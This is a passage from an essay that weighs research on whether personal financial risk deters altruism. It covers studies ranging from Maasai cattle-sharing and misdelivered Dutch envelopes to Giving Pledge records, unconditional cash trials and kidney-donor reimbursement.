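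But each offspring counts for more when everyone has few. In a bad year the combined effect is ½ × 1.5 − 0.5 = +0.25, a gain of 25 per cent of the population average of one. In a good year it is −0.6, a loss of 15 per cent of the average of four. Helping spreads because the gain is larger than the loss. If everyone helped, though, the averages would be 2 and 3.3 offspring, so the gain would fall to 12.5 per cent and the loss would rise to 18 per cent. The population therefore settles at a mixture of helpers and selfish animals.

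dos Santos, Downing and colleagues (2024), in *Altruism and natural selection in a variable environment*, showed that Kennedy and colleagues' simplified formula can mislead. In an exact version of the rule, steadying a relative's reproduction can work for or against helping. What matters is whether the help does most good in years when the population as a whole is doing badly. In their own example, help that removes 3.5 offspring in good years and adds 3.5 in bad ones makes the recipient's reproduction more variable, and selection still favours it.

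Dos Santos and colleagues then examined 17 populations from 15 bird species in which some birds help others raise young. Helping didn't consistently make reproduction steadier. On the scale they used, the average benefit of having helpers was 0.58, while the average effect through variability was −0.04. The effect through variability was negligible in 14 populations and worked against helping in the other three, including the Galápagos mockingbird, which Kennedy and colleagues had used to illustrate how variability could favour helpers. The analysis could not include what helpers gave up, because nobody knows how many young a helper would have raised alone. Still, the idea that animals help as insurance against bad years has more support from theory than from field data.

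Evolution sometimes favours taking risks. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) describes the standard theory of foraging under risk. An animal that has enough food should prefer a steady supply, but one that will starve on its usual ration should gamble on a patch that might hold more. A person close to ruin may likewise take risks that a more comfortable person would refuse. This can explain why someone lends her last $400 to a friend who might later find her a better job, but not why someone gives anonymously, since the giver has no chance of gaining from the gift.

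### Cattle that nobody has to pay back

Maasai herders in East Africa share risk through partnerships they call *osotua*, or "umbilical cord". A partner asks only when he is in need and only for what he needs, and the other gives if he can without endangering his own herd. The gift creates no debt, and the partners would consider it improper to mention one. The Maasai also make livestock loans, called *esile*, or "debt", which the borrower must repay with an animal at least as valuable.

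*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two systems by simulating pairs of households. Each household began with 70 animals and needed at least 64 to support itself. Herds grew by about 3.4 per cent a year on average but sometimes suffered heavy losses from drought or disease. Under the osotua rule, a household with 50 animals would ask a partner with 90 for 14, leaving them with 64 and 76. A partner with 70 would give only 6, keeping the 64 it needed.

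Herds lasted longest under the osotua rule, followed by the debt rule and then no transfers. The osotua rule's advantage over debt was greatest when disasters came in 5 to 10 per cent of years or destroyed 20 to 30 per cent of a herd. A lender in the model could refuse someone who still owed animals, so a household that had bad luck twice might get nothing the second time. The osotua rule also left wealth more equal.

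Neither system consistently beat going it alone, though, unless partners gave at least 80 per cent of the time when the rules required it. Under osotua, people cheat by asking when they aren't in need or refusing when they could give, but cattle are hard to hide. Aktipis and colleagues report that among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders, the size of a man's herd almost perfectly predicted how many animals he owned. Bank balances are easier to conceal, so city dwellers would find it harder to copy the arrangement among acquaintances.

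The herders in this model are neither wealthy nor saintly, but they can keep helping for decades. This is partly because, in line with the risk argument, the rule never requires a household to give so much that it can't support itself, much as Kant limited the duty to help to what one's means allow. Each household also gets outside support in its own bad years, which people who help alone lack.

### Lean seasons

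Experiments on scarcity, the feeling of not having enough of something one needs, have had mixed results. Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024) reviewed them in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour* and concluded that the effect depends largely on whether helping others lets people regain what they lack. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, people who mainly missed their freedom were less willing to cooperate in an economic game and to stay indoors for everyone's sake, while those who mainly missed company were more willing to do both.

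Civai and colleagues review several studies done in farming villages. Afghan farmers punished unfair players less in the lean season than after the harvest. Thai rice farmers favoured their own group less before the harvest than after it, and Guatemalan coffee farmers favoured theirs less before the harvest than during it. In other studies, people who felt short of money preferred local charities to international ones. Civai and colleagues suggest that scarcity encourages people to share when everyone is in the same position and expects leniency or help in return, and to protect themselves when people differ more or don't know what to expect.

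This explanation fits the results, but Civai and colleagues proposed it after seeing them. A harvest also changes how busy and tired people are, not just how much they have. Scarcity also differs from risk. A farmer who knows in May that food will be short until September is poor for a while but not necessarily uncertain. The village studies are therefore better evidence that hardship can make people more considerate than that personal risk does.

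### Giving in the hope of protection

In *Hedging by Giving*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured income risk directly, using the bank records of 74,023 employees in Taiwan from 2013 to 2015. They compared each person's card donations after periods of steady and unsteady pay. When a person's income uncertainty rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a donation in the next quarter rose by 48 per cent and the average amount by 37 per cent. After a quarter with unusually high medical bills, people were nearly four times as likely to donate as usual.

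The cook's example in the previous section predicts the opposite, as does Liu and colleagues' own model for people who give only because they enjoy it. Liu and colleagues attribute this result to "spiritual insurance", the belief that good deeds bring blessings or protection. Their explanation resembles the rival model that Kabir and colleagues planned to test. In a Taiwanese survey, 56 per cent of people who gave to religious organisations said their main reason was to do pious deeds and seek blessings, compared with 22 per cent of those who gave to secular ones. Uncertain income raised the chance of a religious donation by 53 per cent and of a secular one by 39 per cent.

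People also seemed to treat these gifts as a substitute for ordinary insurance. In quarters when they gave to a religious foundation, they spent about $90 (42 per cent) less on insurance. Liu and colleagues found no sign that donors' incomes later became steadier or their health improved.

To see whether the belief itself causes giving, they analysed an experiment on a Chinese crowdfunding site for patients with serious illnesses. The site randomly showed some of its four million visitors a line promising karmic blessings beneath the donation button. The share who donated rose from 5.752 to 5.806 per cent, about one extra donor for every 1,850 people who saw the message. The effect is real but tiny, though one line of text is a weak test of a belief people may have held since childhood.

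The increase in Taiwan was small in absolute terms because few people gave by card. A donation appeared in only 1.46 per cent of quarterly records, so a rise of 48 per cent means about seven more donations per thousand people per quarter. The records exclude cash gifts, so some of the increase could come from people switching to cards. A typical donation was about $94, or 0.8 per cent of average quarterly income, and the people in the study earned more than most Taiwanese. The study is good evidence that uncertainty can prompt small gifts, but we can learn little from it about whether people facing ruin make large ones.

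### Is it still altruism if helping pays?

A defender of the risk argument can reply that none of this counts against it, because it concerns help without repayment and everyone described here expects something back. Peters and Adamou would largely agree. They present sharing as good for the person who shares, and they think it looks altruistic because people consider one transfer on its own.

A helper can expect a return and still be altruistic, as long as they don't require one. One way to distinguish altruism from exchange is to ask whether they would still help after learning that nothing would come back.

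Most pooling fails this test. A farmer who shares grain only because it raises her long-run growth would stop sharing if the pool closed to her. The exceptions are members who stay when pooling no longer benefits them, such as a farmer whose partner's average growth has fallen below −3 per cent, or a rich person who will not live the 17 years needed to break even. They have no reason to stay under the model, so any who do must have another motive, such as loyalty or concern for the partner.

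Evans's generous players meet one condition for altruism, because they get nothing back for the part of an offer that exceeds what the other player would have accepted. But altruism also requires a sacrifice, and in evolutionary terms these players make none. In Evans's model, having less wealth doesn't reduce players' chance of survival as long as they have some.

Help between relatives is altruistic in the biologist's sense, because the helper has fewer offspring and the benefit goes to copies of its genes in someone else. The reply is weakest here, because a man who dies saving his brothers receives nothing unless his genes' success counts as a return to him. However, the risk argument mostly concerns help to unrelated strangers, whose relatedness to the helper (r) is close to zero, and Hamilton's rule does not support costly help to them.

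The Taiwanese donors are harder to classify. They gave to strangers who could not repay them, and Liu and colleagues found no material benefit. But those who wanted blessings expected something in return, and might have stopped giving if they had lost their faith. The secular gifts are a more convincing case of altruism, since they also rose with uncertainty even though most secular donors in the survey gave reasons other than blessings. Some people may have become more sympathetic after a worrying few months themselves. Liu and colleagues accept that this could raise donations but argue that it wouldn't explain why religious donors bought less insurance. Risk prompted those donors to give more and may also have left them less able to absorb the next loss.

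Osotua partners partly pass the test. A young herder who enters a partnership presumably expects to need it, so the relationship as a whole works like insurance. But the rule doesn't let him stop giving if that expectation fails. Aktipis and colleagues report that the Maasai regard these relationships as unbreakable, and suggest that if anything could end one, it would be greed, stinginess or irresponsibility, not misfortune. A man whose partner has lost everything and is too old to rebuild must keep giving what he can spare, even though he is unlikely to get anything back.

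Even where such help is only insurance, it weakens the risk argument's assumption that people of ordinary means have no other protection against loss. A herder who can count on his partner for cattle after a drought has that protection. It can also cover what he loses by helping people outside the partnership, provided his partner doesn't consider those gifts reckless.

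## Do richer people help more?

People who rely on sharing to get by, as the Maasai herders do, might also become kinder to strangers who will never help them in return. Poorer people would then be more helpful than richer ones, as *Having less, giving more* (Piff, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) reported. The paper compared people by socioeconomic status (their standing in income or wealth, education and occupation), which psychologists often call social class. Across four studies, lower-status participants gave more points to a stranger in a dictator game, favoured donating a larger share of a salary to charity, sent more to a partner in a trust game, and spent more time helping a lab partner who had arrived late. Piff and colleagues attributed the difference to compassion and a stronger commitment to equality.

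If this were true of large sacrifices, the facts would be the opposite of what the risk argument claims. But the participants in these four studies gave up points or some of their time, or gave an opinion about salaries, and even the largest study had about 150 people.

The result fits what *Social class and prosociality* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2025) calls the risk management perspective. On this view, people with few resources face more threats and uncertainty, so they build networks of mutual aid and get into the habit of helping. The rival resource perspective holds that the same help is a bigger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one, so poorer people help less even if they care as much. The argument about personal risk is a form of the resource perspective in which a possible loss, as well as a certain one, can deter people from helping.

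### Larger samples

Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, looked for the same effect in large national surveys and found the reverse. Among 9,363 German households, a rise of one standard deviation in status roughly doubled the odds that a household had given to charity in the past year. Figures for 32,090 American households were almost identical. Higher-status people also volunteered more, helped more in everyday situations, and were more trusting and trustworthy towards a stranger in an economic game. Poorer people did not score higher in any of the eight analyses. In 2020, Stamos, Lange and colleagues ran two preregistered replications and found no significant effect in either direction.

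Wu and colleagues combined 471 studies from 60 societies, with about 2.3 million participants. The studies measured "prosociality", psychologists' word for anything that benefits others, whether or not it costs the helper anything, so they cover more than altruism. The average correlation between status and prosociality was 0.065, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 52 per cent of people in the higher-status half will be more helpful than the median person, compared with 48 per cent in the lower-status half.

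The correlation between social class and helping was 0.079 when people actually committed money, time or other resources, and 0.039 when they only stated an intention. In *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025), an article from Wu's institute, co-author Shenghua Luan attributes the difference to what people are able to do. If so, the wish to help varies less between classes than actual helping does.

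Another possible explanation is that richer people help partly for the sake of their reputation, which is an indirect return. The correlation was 0.065 when others could see the help, but only 0.016 in private. However, only a few studies made this comparison, and a large field experiment in the Netherlands, described below, found a wide gap even when nobody seemed to be watching.

### What a small correlation can support

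A correlation of 0.065 between status and helping is enough to reject the claim that poorer people are generally more helpful, but not to conclude that money makes people helpful. The psychology news site PsyPost points out that many of the studies were only correlational and that most come from rich Western countries.

It also cannot show that most people who keep helping are wealthy, because so few people are wealthy. If 5 per cent of adults were wealthy, and they were twice as likely as everyone else to keep making large sacrifices for strangers, they would still be only about one in ten of those who do so. To make up half, they would have to be 19 times as likely. The Dutch experiment compared some of the richest and poorest households in a city, and even there the rich were only about twice as likely to help.

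A small correlation doesn't refute the risk argument either. Most surveys ask whether someone gave money or helped a stranger recently, so a $5 gift counts the same as a $5,000 one. In the cook's case, risk made little difference until she could lose almost everything she had. If that is typical, status could predict dangerous gifts strongly but small ones only weakly, and a correlation averaged over mostly small acts wouldn't show the difference.

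### Money, time and recent hardship

One way to test the argument more directly is to separate help that costs money from help that doesn't. *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* (Vanags, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) does this with a survey of 80,337 people in 76 countries. Respondents reported whether they had donated money, volunteered or helped a stranger in the past month. They also reported their household income, how they felt about their finances, and whether they had been unable to provide food or shelter in the past year.

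The numbers below are odds ratios for a rise of one standard deviation, adjusted for age, gender, health and mathematical ability. A ratio above 1 means better-off people were more likely to help. The last column shows only the direction.

| In the past month | Higher income | Feeling better off | Recent lack of food or shelter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donated money | 1.56 | 1.38 | Less likely |
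| Volunteered | 1.16 | 1.22 | More likely |
| Helped a stranger | 1.27 | 1.20 | More likely |

If 30 per cent of people with average incomes donated, about 40 per cent of people with incomes one standard deviation higher would donate. From the same 30 per cent baseline, the rate would rise to about 35 per cent for helping a stranger and 33 per cent for volunteering. People with higher incomes were more likely to donate in 52 of the 57 countries with data. People who felt financially comfortable were also more helpful on every measure, contrary to what Vanags and colleagues had expected.

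The last column, the most interesting for the risk argument, shows that people who had recently been unable to provide food or shelter gave less money but more time and help. Someone who has just been through that knows how much they might need their last $100, but they can carry a stranger's shopping without risking next month's rent. Cicero made much the same distinction between giving money and giving service. The pattern suggests that hardship makes people less willing to give money without making them less willing to help.

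Another explanation is that people who have lost work may have more free time, or may live where strangers more often need help. Low income on its own was associated with less volunteering and less helping, so having little money seems to be a different experience from having recently gone without necessities. All of these findings rely on people's own reports at a single time. Vanags and colleagues mention that being helpful could lead to higher income, rather than the reverse, because helpful people may do better at work.

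### At a distance and face to face

Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, argue that each perspective is right about different situations. In their account, working-class people grow up relying on those around them and come to see themselves as connected to others. This prompts them to help a person in front of them, but lack of money holds them back when helping is expensive.

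They began by reanalysing part of Wu and colleagues' data, keeping only objective measures of status and actual behaviour. That left 245 studies with 679,721 participants. They then sorted the results by whether the help cost money and whether the helper dealt directly with the person in need. The average correlations between status and helping were:

| | Face to face | At a distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
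| Help costs money | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Help costs no money | 0.02 | 0.08 |

At a distance, status mattered more when help cost money, as the resource perspective predicts. Face to face, status hardly mattered, whether or not the help cost money. The account by Stark and colleagues implies that poorer people should help more than richer ones in face-to-face encounters where no money is involved, but the correlation between status and helping in those cases wasn't negative. They suggest that helping in person usually requires something else, such as time, which is plausible but untested. The published table also contains an error somewhere, because its total numbers of results for help that cost money and help that didn't are the reverse of what the individual cells add up to. Their regression doesn't depend on those totals, and it also found a stronger link with status when help cost money.

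The garage counter belongs in the top left cell, since the stranger is standing there and wants $400. Status barely predicted helping in such cases, but this is weaker evidence against the risk argument than it first appears, because the group includes studies in which people share money with a partner, often in games with small stakes. Nobody has shown that someone with $700 is as likely to hand over $400 as someone with $70,000.

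For their second study, Stark and colleagues used a German survey of 8,525 people, many of them interviewed more than once, between 2010 and 2020. Higher-status people were more satisfied with their household income, and satisfied people gave a larger share of their income to charity. The survey's measure of face-to-face help was hours spent caring for someone who needed care. Lower-status people felt less in control of how their lives were going, and people who felt that way spent more time caring. This indirect effect was statistically significant, but each one-unit drop in status was associated with 0.003 more hours of caring per working day, or about 11 seconds. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since looking after a sick parent could well make people feel less in control of their lives.

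The third study was an online experiment with 958 people. Each received either $0.50 or $2 and decided how much to share with a partner who had nothing. Half played the dictator game and half played the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the partner refuses the offer.

| | Partner has no say | Partner can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received $0.50 | $0.15 (30%) | $0.24 (48%) |
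| Received $2 | $0.55 (28%) | $0.80 (40%) |

Stark and colleagues conclude that having more made people share more. Participants with $2 did give more money, but a slightly smaller proportion of what they had. The larger offers in the ultimatum game are weak evidence of concern for others, because anyone who fears a refusal has a selfish reason to offer more. The $2 was also a windfall, so these participants were in no danger however much they gave.

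### The misdelivered envelopes

Surveys depend on honest answers, and in experiments with money, $10 means less to a rich participant than to a poor one. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) avoided both problems in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* by observing what people did with mail addressed to someone else.

The researchers chose 180 rich and 180 poor households in a medium-sized Dutch city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million and €27,000 respectively. Someone in a mail company uniform put a stamped envelope in each mailbox, as if by mistake. It was addressed to a man called Joost in a middle-class neighbourhood. The envelope was semi-transparent, so the household could see a postcard on which Joost's grandfather had written that he was sending him money. Half the envelopes held a €5 or €20 note, and the other half held a bank-transfer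 card for the same amounts, which only Joost could use. To return the envelope, the household just had to drop it in a public mailbox, which people in a survey expected to take about three minutes.

| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank-transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Cash | 77% | 28% |
| Both together | 81% | 38% |

The amount of cash made no difference. Including cash lowered the return rate by 20 percentage points among poor households and by 9 among rich ones, as one would expect if the poor needed the money more. However, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Need for the cash also can't explain the gap between rich and poor for bank cards, which were worthless to anyone but Joost.

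Andreoni and colleagues tested several other explanations for why poor households returned fewer envelopes. They posted 85 envelopes from the same neighbourhoods to Joost's correct address, and all but one arrived, so lost post was not the reason. In a survey of 45 social-housing tenants, 89 per cent knew how to return a misdelivered letter. When a new version of the postcard described Joost as waiting for social housing and struggling with bills, poor households returned 53 per cent, about the same as before. Finally, the researchers offered some households €20 for themselves if they posted an enclosed envelope. Poor households posted 60 per cent and rich ones 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. So poor households could manage the errand nearly as often as rich ones when they stood to gain.

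In the Netherlands, wages and benefits usually arrive in the last week of the month. Poor households' return rate fell by about 8 percentage points for each week after payday, while rich households' rate showed no trend. Poor households that received envelopes long after payday were presumably no less kind than those that received them soon after, so lack of money itself seems to have kept some from doing a three-minute favour.

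Financial pressure doesn't account for the whole gap. For bank cards, the researchers estimate that rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return the envelope right after payday. *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that rich and poor care equally about others after allowing for the pressures of poverty and the greater value of money to the poor. The 2021 article is more cautious and says the data can't identify what causes the remaining difference, which might include education or social standing.

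This is the strongest evidence that richer people are at least as helpful as poorer ones, but it is more about poverty than risk, because posting an envelope exposes nobody to ruin and running short before payday is predictable. The gap would be about 0.44 as a correlation, much larger than in the combined studies, partly because the researchers picked households only from the two ends of the wealth distribution.

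### A stamp as the price of helping

Grueter, Ingram and colleagues (2016), in *Human altruistic tendencies vary with both the costliness of selfless acts*, varied the cost of a similar favour. They dropped 300 addressed letters on pavements in 15 suburbs of Perth, Australia. Half had stamps, and anyone who wanted to post one of the others had to pay for a stamp. Finders returned 92 of the 150 stamped letters and 46 of the 150 unstamped ones.

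People in richer suburbs returned more of both kinds. Each step up a ten-step scale of affluence added about 3.5 percentage points to the return rate, so going from the bottom to the top made about as much difference as a stamp did.

If cost mainly deters people who can't afford it, a missing stamp should have reduced returns more in the poor suburbs. Grueter and colleagues found no significant sign of this. But nearly everyone can afford a stamp, and 20 letters per suburb is too few to detect a modest difference, so this counts only slightly against the argument. The price of a stamp and the bother of buying one were enough to halve returns, which shows that a small cost can easily put people off even when it poses no risk of ruin. The method is also cruder than the Dutch one, since nobody knows who picked up each letter or how much money they had.

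### How much of their income do people give?

Regular donations are closer to sustained altruism than returning a letter, which happens only once. People often say that the poor give a larger share of what they have. Korndörfer and colleagues cite American figures for 2007 in which donors with an average income of $10,531 gave 4.3 per cent of it to charity, while those averaging $158,388 gave 2.1 per cent.

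These figures leave out non-donors, and poorer households are much more likely to give nothing. If 20 per cent of the poorer group and 60 per cent of the richer group gave, the average over all households would be 0.86 per cent for the poorer group and 1.26 per cent for the richer one. When Korndörfer and colleagues included non-donors, the share of income given rose with status in both Germany and the United States. It averaged about 0.4 per cent of after-tax income in each country, though the American figure counts gifts to charities but not to churches.

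Meer and Priday (2021), in *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions*, used an American survey that includes religious giving and follows the same households for years. Better-off households were more likely to give and gave larger amounts. In an interview for The NonProfit Times' *Episode 27*, Priday said that households at most income levels give about 2 per cent of their income, but that this share rises with wealth. Writing for EconoFact, he added that many "low-income" donors are retired people who have little income but live on substantial savings.

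Giving seems to follow savings more closely than it follows pay. This fits the risk argument better than most of the survey evidence does, because savings let people absorb a loss. Stark and colleagues also cite earlier research that found a particularly strong link between giving and permanent, steady income. But neither finding can separate the effect of risk from that of simply having more money.

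With logarithmic utility, losing 2 per cent of one's resources reduces utility by the same amount however much one has, so rich people who give the usual 2 per cent make no greater sacrifice than poor people who do. The millions of ordinary people who give a steady 2 per cent are not counterexamples to the risk argument, because that loss is neither large nor uncertain.

### Do they keep giving?

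Most of these surveys can't show whether risk makes helpers who lack reserves quit sooner. Meer and Priday come closer, because some of their estimates compare each household with itself in other years. Households were more likely to give, and gave more, when they had more resources. Traits that don't change from year to year, such as a generous upbringing, can't explain that difference.

But people who give less in a lean year haven't necessarily stopped for good. The filter would be real if the donors who stopped after losing a job were mostly those without savings, and most of them never resumed. If they resumed once they found work, they would only have paused, as the cook did to rebuild her savings.

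People at the other end of the scale can absorb almost any loss. In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, either while alive or at death. In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) examined the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year. For each, they calculated the amount given so far as a share of that amount plus remaining wealth. Among the living, only Laura and John Arnold had passed one half. They had given about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, a share of 62 per cent. Of the 22 American signers from all years who had died, 8 had given at least half, counting bequests.

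Living signers have until death to keep their promise, and some of the estates are still unsettled. Collins and colleagues work for a think tank that is critical of billionaire philanthropy, and they had to compile the gifts from public announcements and press reports because the Giving Pledge doesn't track them. In reply to the findings, a spokeswoman for the pledge told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it had mobilised billions and that each signer gives in their own way. The 2010 signers had given about $206 billion, about 80 per cent of it to private foundations, where donors no longer own the money but often still influence how it is spent.

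Many signers fell behind because their fortunes grew faster than they gave. The 32 who signed in 2010 and were still billionaires had become 283 per cent richer, or 166 per cent after inflation. Someone with a $10 billion fortune that grows by 10 per cent a year could give away 5 per cent of it at the end of each year. After 15 years she would have given $11.4 billion, more than her original fortune, and would still have $19.4 billion. By Collins and colleagues' measure, she would have given only 37 per cent. Her giving would never reduce her reserves, so unlike the cook, she wouldn't have to rebuild them between commitments.

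Wealth clearly makes it possible to keep giving, but it doesn't seem to make people give. Only about 13 per cent of American billionaires had signed the Giving Pledge, and signing is a poor guide to who gives. George Soros never signed, yet he has given away 76 per cent of his fortune, compared with 30 per cent for Buffett, who has given more in dollars, according to Forbes figures reported by Fortune (2026). The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised 80 per cent of their wealth, which could come to nearly $80 billion, but their newer pledge is also voluntary and revocable, according to a company filing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

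Of the 22 Giving Pledge signers who had died, only Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, had given away his entire fortune, about $8 billion, while alive. He lived modestly afterwards. He had to be rich to give that much, but other signers were just as rich and kept most of their money.

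## Does removing the risk make people help more?

Richer and poorer people differ in more than security, so comparing them can't show whether security itself makes people more helpful. Experiments avoid this problem by giving money to some people and not to others, or by offering to cover the cost of helping. If fear of loss holds people back, those who get the money or the offer should help more.

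### Ten thousand dollars to spend

Two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports that recipients spent an average of more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including almost $1,700 in donations to charity. The researchers had asked half of the recipients to share their spending decisions on Twitter and half to keep them private. The two groups spent similar amounts on others, though the researchers had expected the public group to be more generous. Most recipients therefore don't seem to have been giving for recognition.

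This is hard to reconcile with the view that people are generous only when little is at stake, but it is weaker evidence about risk. According to My Modern Met's *Scientists Gave People $10,000 To Study How Generous They Would Be*, recipients had to spend the money within three months and could not save or invest it. If the warehouse worker had $10,000 that she could keep, every dollar she gave away would leave her less to fall back on. Under the experiment's rules, she would be equally exposed to a cut in her hours whether she spent a dollar on her mother or on a new television, unless she paid her rent with the gift and saved her wages. "Benefited others" is also a loose standard, since a family holiday benefits the person who pays for it too.

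The experiment had a control group of 100 people, who received only $25 for each survey they completed (Pinker, *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*). *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) used this group to show that the money made recipients happier. The spending figures have no such comparison, so they show how people divide a windfall but not whether it makes them more willing to help with their own money.

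*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* describes an experiment on how the size of a windfall affects giving. Participants promised charity a fraction of a lottery prize before they knew whether they had won. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000, with about 170 people in each group. As the prize grew, people promised more money but a smaller fraction of the prize. €1,000 was roughly a month's pay for people their age, and they still promised about 20 per cent of it. A promise like this carries no personal risk, because people pay only if they win and still end up richer.

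### Money every month

A steady payment comes closer to removing personal risk, because people can save it and plan around it. For three years from November 2020, the American research organisation OpenResearch paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Another 2,000 similar people got $50 a month, according to Outlook India's *Sam Altman Gave $1,000 a Month for Three Years*. Participants' household incomes averaged about $30,000 a year.

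OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) gives the effect on spending, compared with the people who received $50:

| Household income at the start | Extra support to others, per month | Extra spending of all kinds, per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below the poverty line | $25 | $294 |
| One to two times the poverty line | $29 | $427 |
| Two to three times the poverty line | $10 | $71 |
| All recipients | $22 | $310 |

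Neither figure for the best-off group is statistically significant. "Support to others" includes gifts to friends and family and donations to charity, but also loans, which the borrower may repay, and alimony, which the law may require.

The $22 was a rise of 26 per cent, so people in the control group must have been spending about $85 a month on others. The extra $950 a month raised recipients' household income by about 38 per cent, or somewhat less because some chose to work fewer hours. The result would be nearly the same if people always spent a fixed share of their income on others. The trial therefore gives little evidence that three years of greater security made people more generous, beyond the effect of having more to give.

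The poorer recipients increased their support most, as one would expect if shortage had been holding them back. But OpenResearch calls these comparisons exploratory, and poorer people may have relatives with more urgent needs. One recipient, Zelda, had borrowed from her sister-in-law when the electricity company cut off her supply. Once the payments began, her sister-in-law and mother-in-law borrowed from her instead. OpenResearch's *The Financial Gift That Keeps on Giving*, based on interviews with 156 participants, describes another recipient who sent $50 to $65 a month to a homeless friend in Tunisia. Others told nobody about the payments because they expected relatives to ask for a share. A woman who was paying her unemployed father's bills wondered when she could get on with her own life.

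### A year's income in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly made much larger transfers relative to what recipients had in a trial covering 653 villages in western Kenya. In randomly chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, a sign of poverty, received about $1,000 in three payments over eight months. This was about three-quarters of what such a household spent in a year. Walker (2017), in *Essays on Field Experiments in Development Economics*, compared these households with similar ones in villages that received nothing.

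About a year and a half after the transfers, recipients were sending about 400 shillings, or $4, more per year to other households. This was an increase of 25 per cent, while their own consumption had risen by only 12 per cent. But $4 is less than half of one per cent of the transfer. The share of households that sent anything stayed at about 61 per cent, so the money enabled existing helpers to send more but did not lead other people to start helping. Most of the increase went to relatives. Contributions to community fundraisers for funerals, weddings and other people's school fees hardly changed.

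The survey may have missed gifts that recipients made as soon as the money arrived. Recipients may also have made some of the gifts reluctantly. Walker cites an earlier experiment in Kenya in which women gave up part of their expected earnings to hide their income from other participants, some of whom might have asked for a share.

Households that weren't poor enough to qualify for money from GiveDirectly, but lived in the same villages, also sent about $3 more. Perhaps recipients' spending raised their neighbours' incomes.

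### Building a reserve first

People who can't count on a windfall can save before they take a risk for others. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, recommends saving at least six months of living expenses before a risky career move, such as leaving a job to start a charity. For a teacher who spends $2,500 a month, that is at least $15,000.

This advice assumes that an ordinary earner can build up the capacity to absorb loss, whereas in the risk argument people either have it or lack it. The drawback is delay, because the teacher will need more than four years if she can save $300 a month, and by then she may have a mortgage or have lost interest. The advice is sensible, but it is based more on reasoning than on trials.

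80,000 Hours has also argued that people should be less cautious with money they intend to give away than with money they live on. People benefit less from each extra dollar they keep, but a large malaria charity can buy almost as many bed nets with a second $100,000 as with the first. Donors therefore have little reason to accept a smaller expected donation in exchange for certainty.

Suppose the teacher can either give $10,000 a year for certain or join a venture that has a one-in-ten chance of letting her give $200,000 a year and otherwise leaves her nothing to give. The venture would raise her average gift to $20,000 a year, so the malaria charity should prefer it. But if failure also meant losing her salary, she would have a nine-in-ten chance of living on her savings for a while. She therefore needs the reserve first, because the case for taking the risk applies only to money she can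 do without.

How much risk an altruist should take also depends on who receives the gift and what other donors own. A small shelter that will close without $10,000 gains little from a one-in-ten chance of $200,000. If many donors own shares in the same industry, they will all be rich in the same years, when another donation does the least good. Altruists who ignore this will take too much risk, even with money they never planned to spend on themselves.

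### Covering a kidney donor's losses

Organ donation gives a more direct test, because programmes exist to repay part of what donors lose. *Strategic Innovations to Reduce Disincentives and Increase Living Kidney Donation* (Leonberg-Yoo, Redfield and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 59 per cent of Americans say in surveys that they might be willing to donate a kidney, but only about 6,000 people a year do so while alive. The paper also cites a national survey in which most adults would consider donating to a stranger if their loved ones would get priority for any transplant they later needed and if donating would not bring large medical bills. Both conditions protect the donor against a future loss, but agreeing to a survey question is far easier than having surgery.

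The recipient's insurance usually pays for at least part of the donor's medical care, but donors face other costs. *Managing the Costs of Routine Follow-up Care After Living Kidney Donation* reports direct costs of $900 to $19,900 per donor from the first evaluation to a year after surgery, in addition to lost wages. Donors who do manual or skilled trade work are especially vulnerable because they may need a long time off.

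Since 2008, the National Living Donor Assistance Center, a federally funded American programme, has reimbursed low-income donors up to $6,000 for travel and related expenses. In *Subsidizing Altruism in Living Organ Donation*, Schnier, Merion and colleagues compared changes at transplant centres that began applying for this money with changes at centres that had not yet applied. They estimate that the programme raised the number of living kidney transplants at participating centres by about 14 per cent. But each centre decided when to apply, and a centre might have applied because it already had more willing donors. The researchers checked for this in several ways and got similar results, though they acknowledge that the problem makes it difficult to claim cause and effect.

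The estimate is also suspiciously large. If the programme caused the whole increase, about one in eight donors at those centres would not have donated without it. Yet only 426 of the country's 5,619 living kidney donors in 2012, or about one in 13, received assistance. More than 80 per cent of centres had used the programme by then, so the estimate implies more additional donors than the programme assisted.

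Donors' own accounts suggest a smaller effect. *Breaking Barriers and Bridging Gaps* reports that 8 to 10 per cent of American living donors use the programme, and that over three-quarters of them said afterwards that they would not have donated without it. If they were right, the programme accounts for 6 to 7.5 per cent of living donors. Some probably overstated its importance out of gratitude, but others might have gone into debt to donate if nobody had offered to pay.

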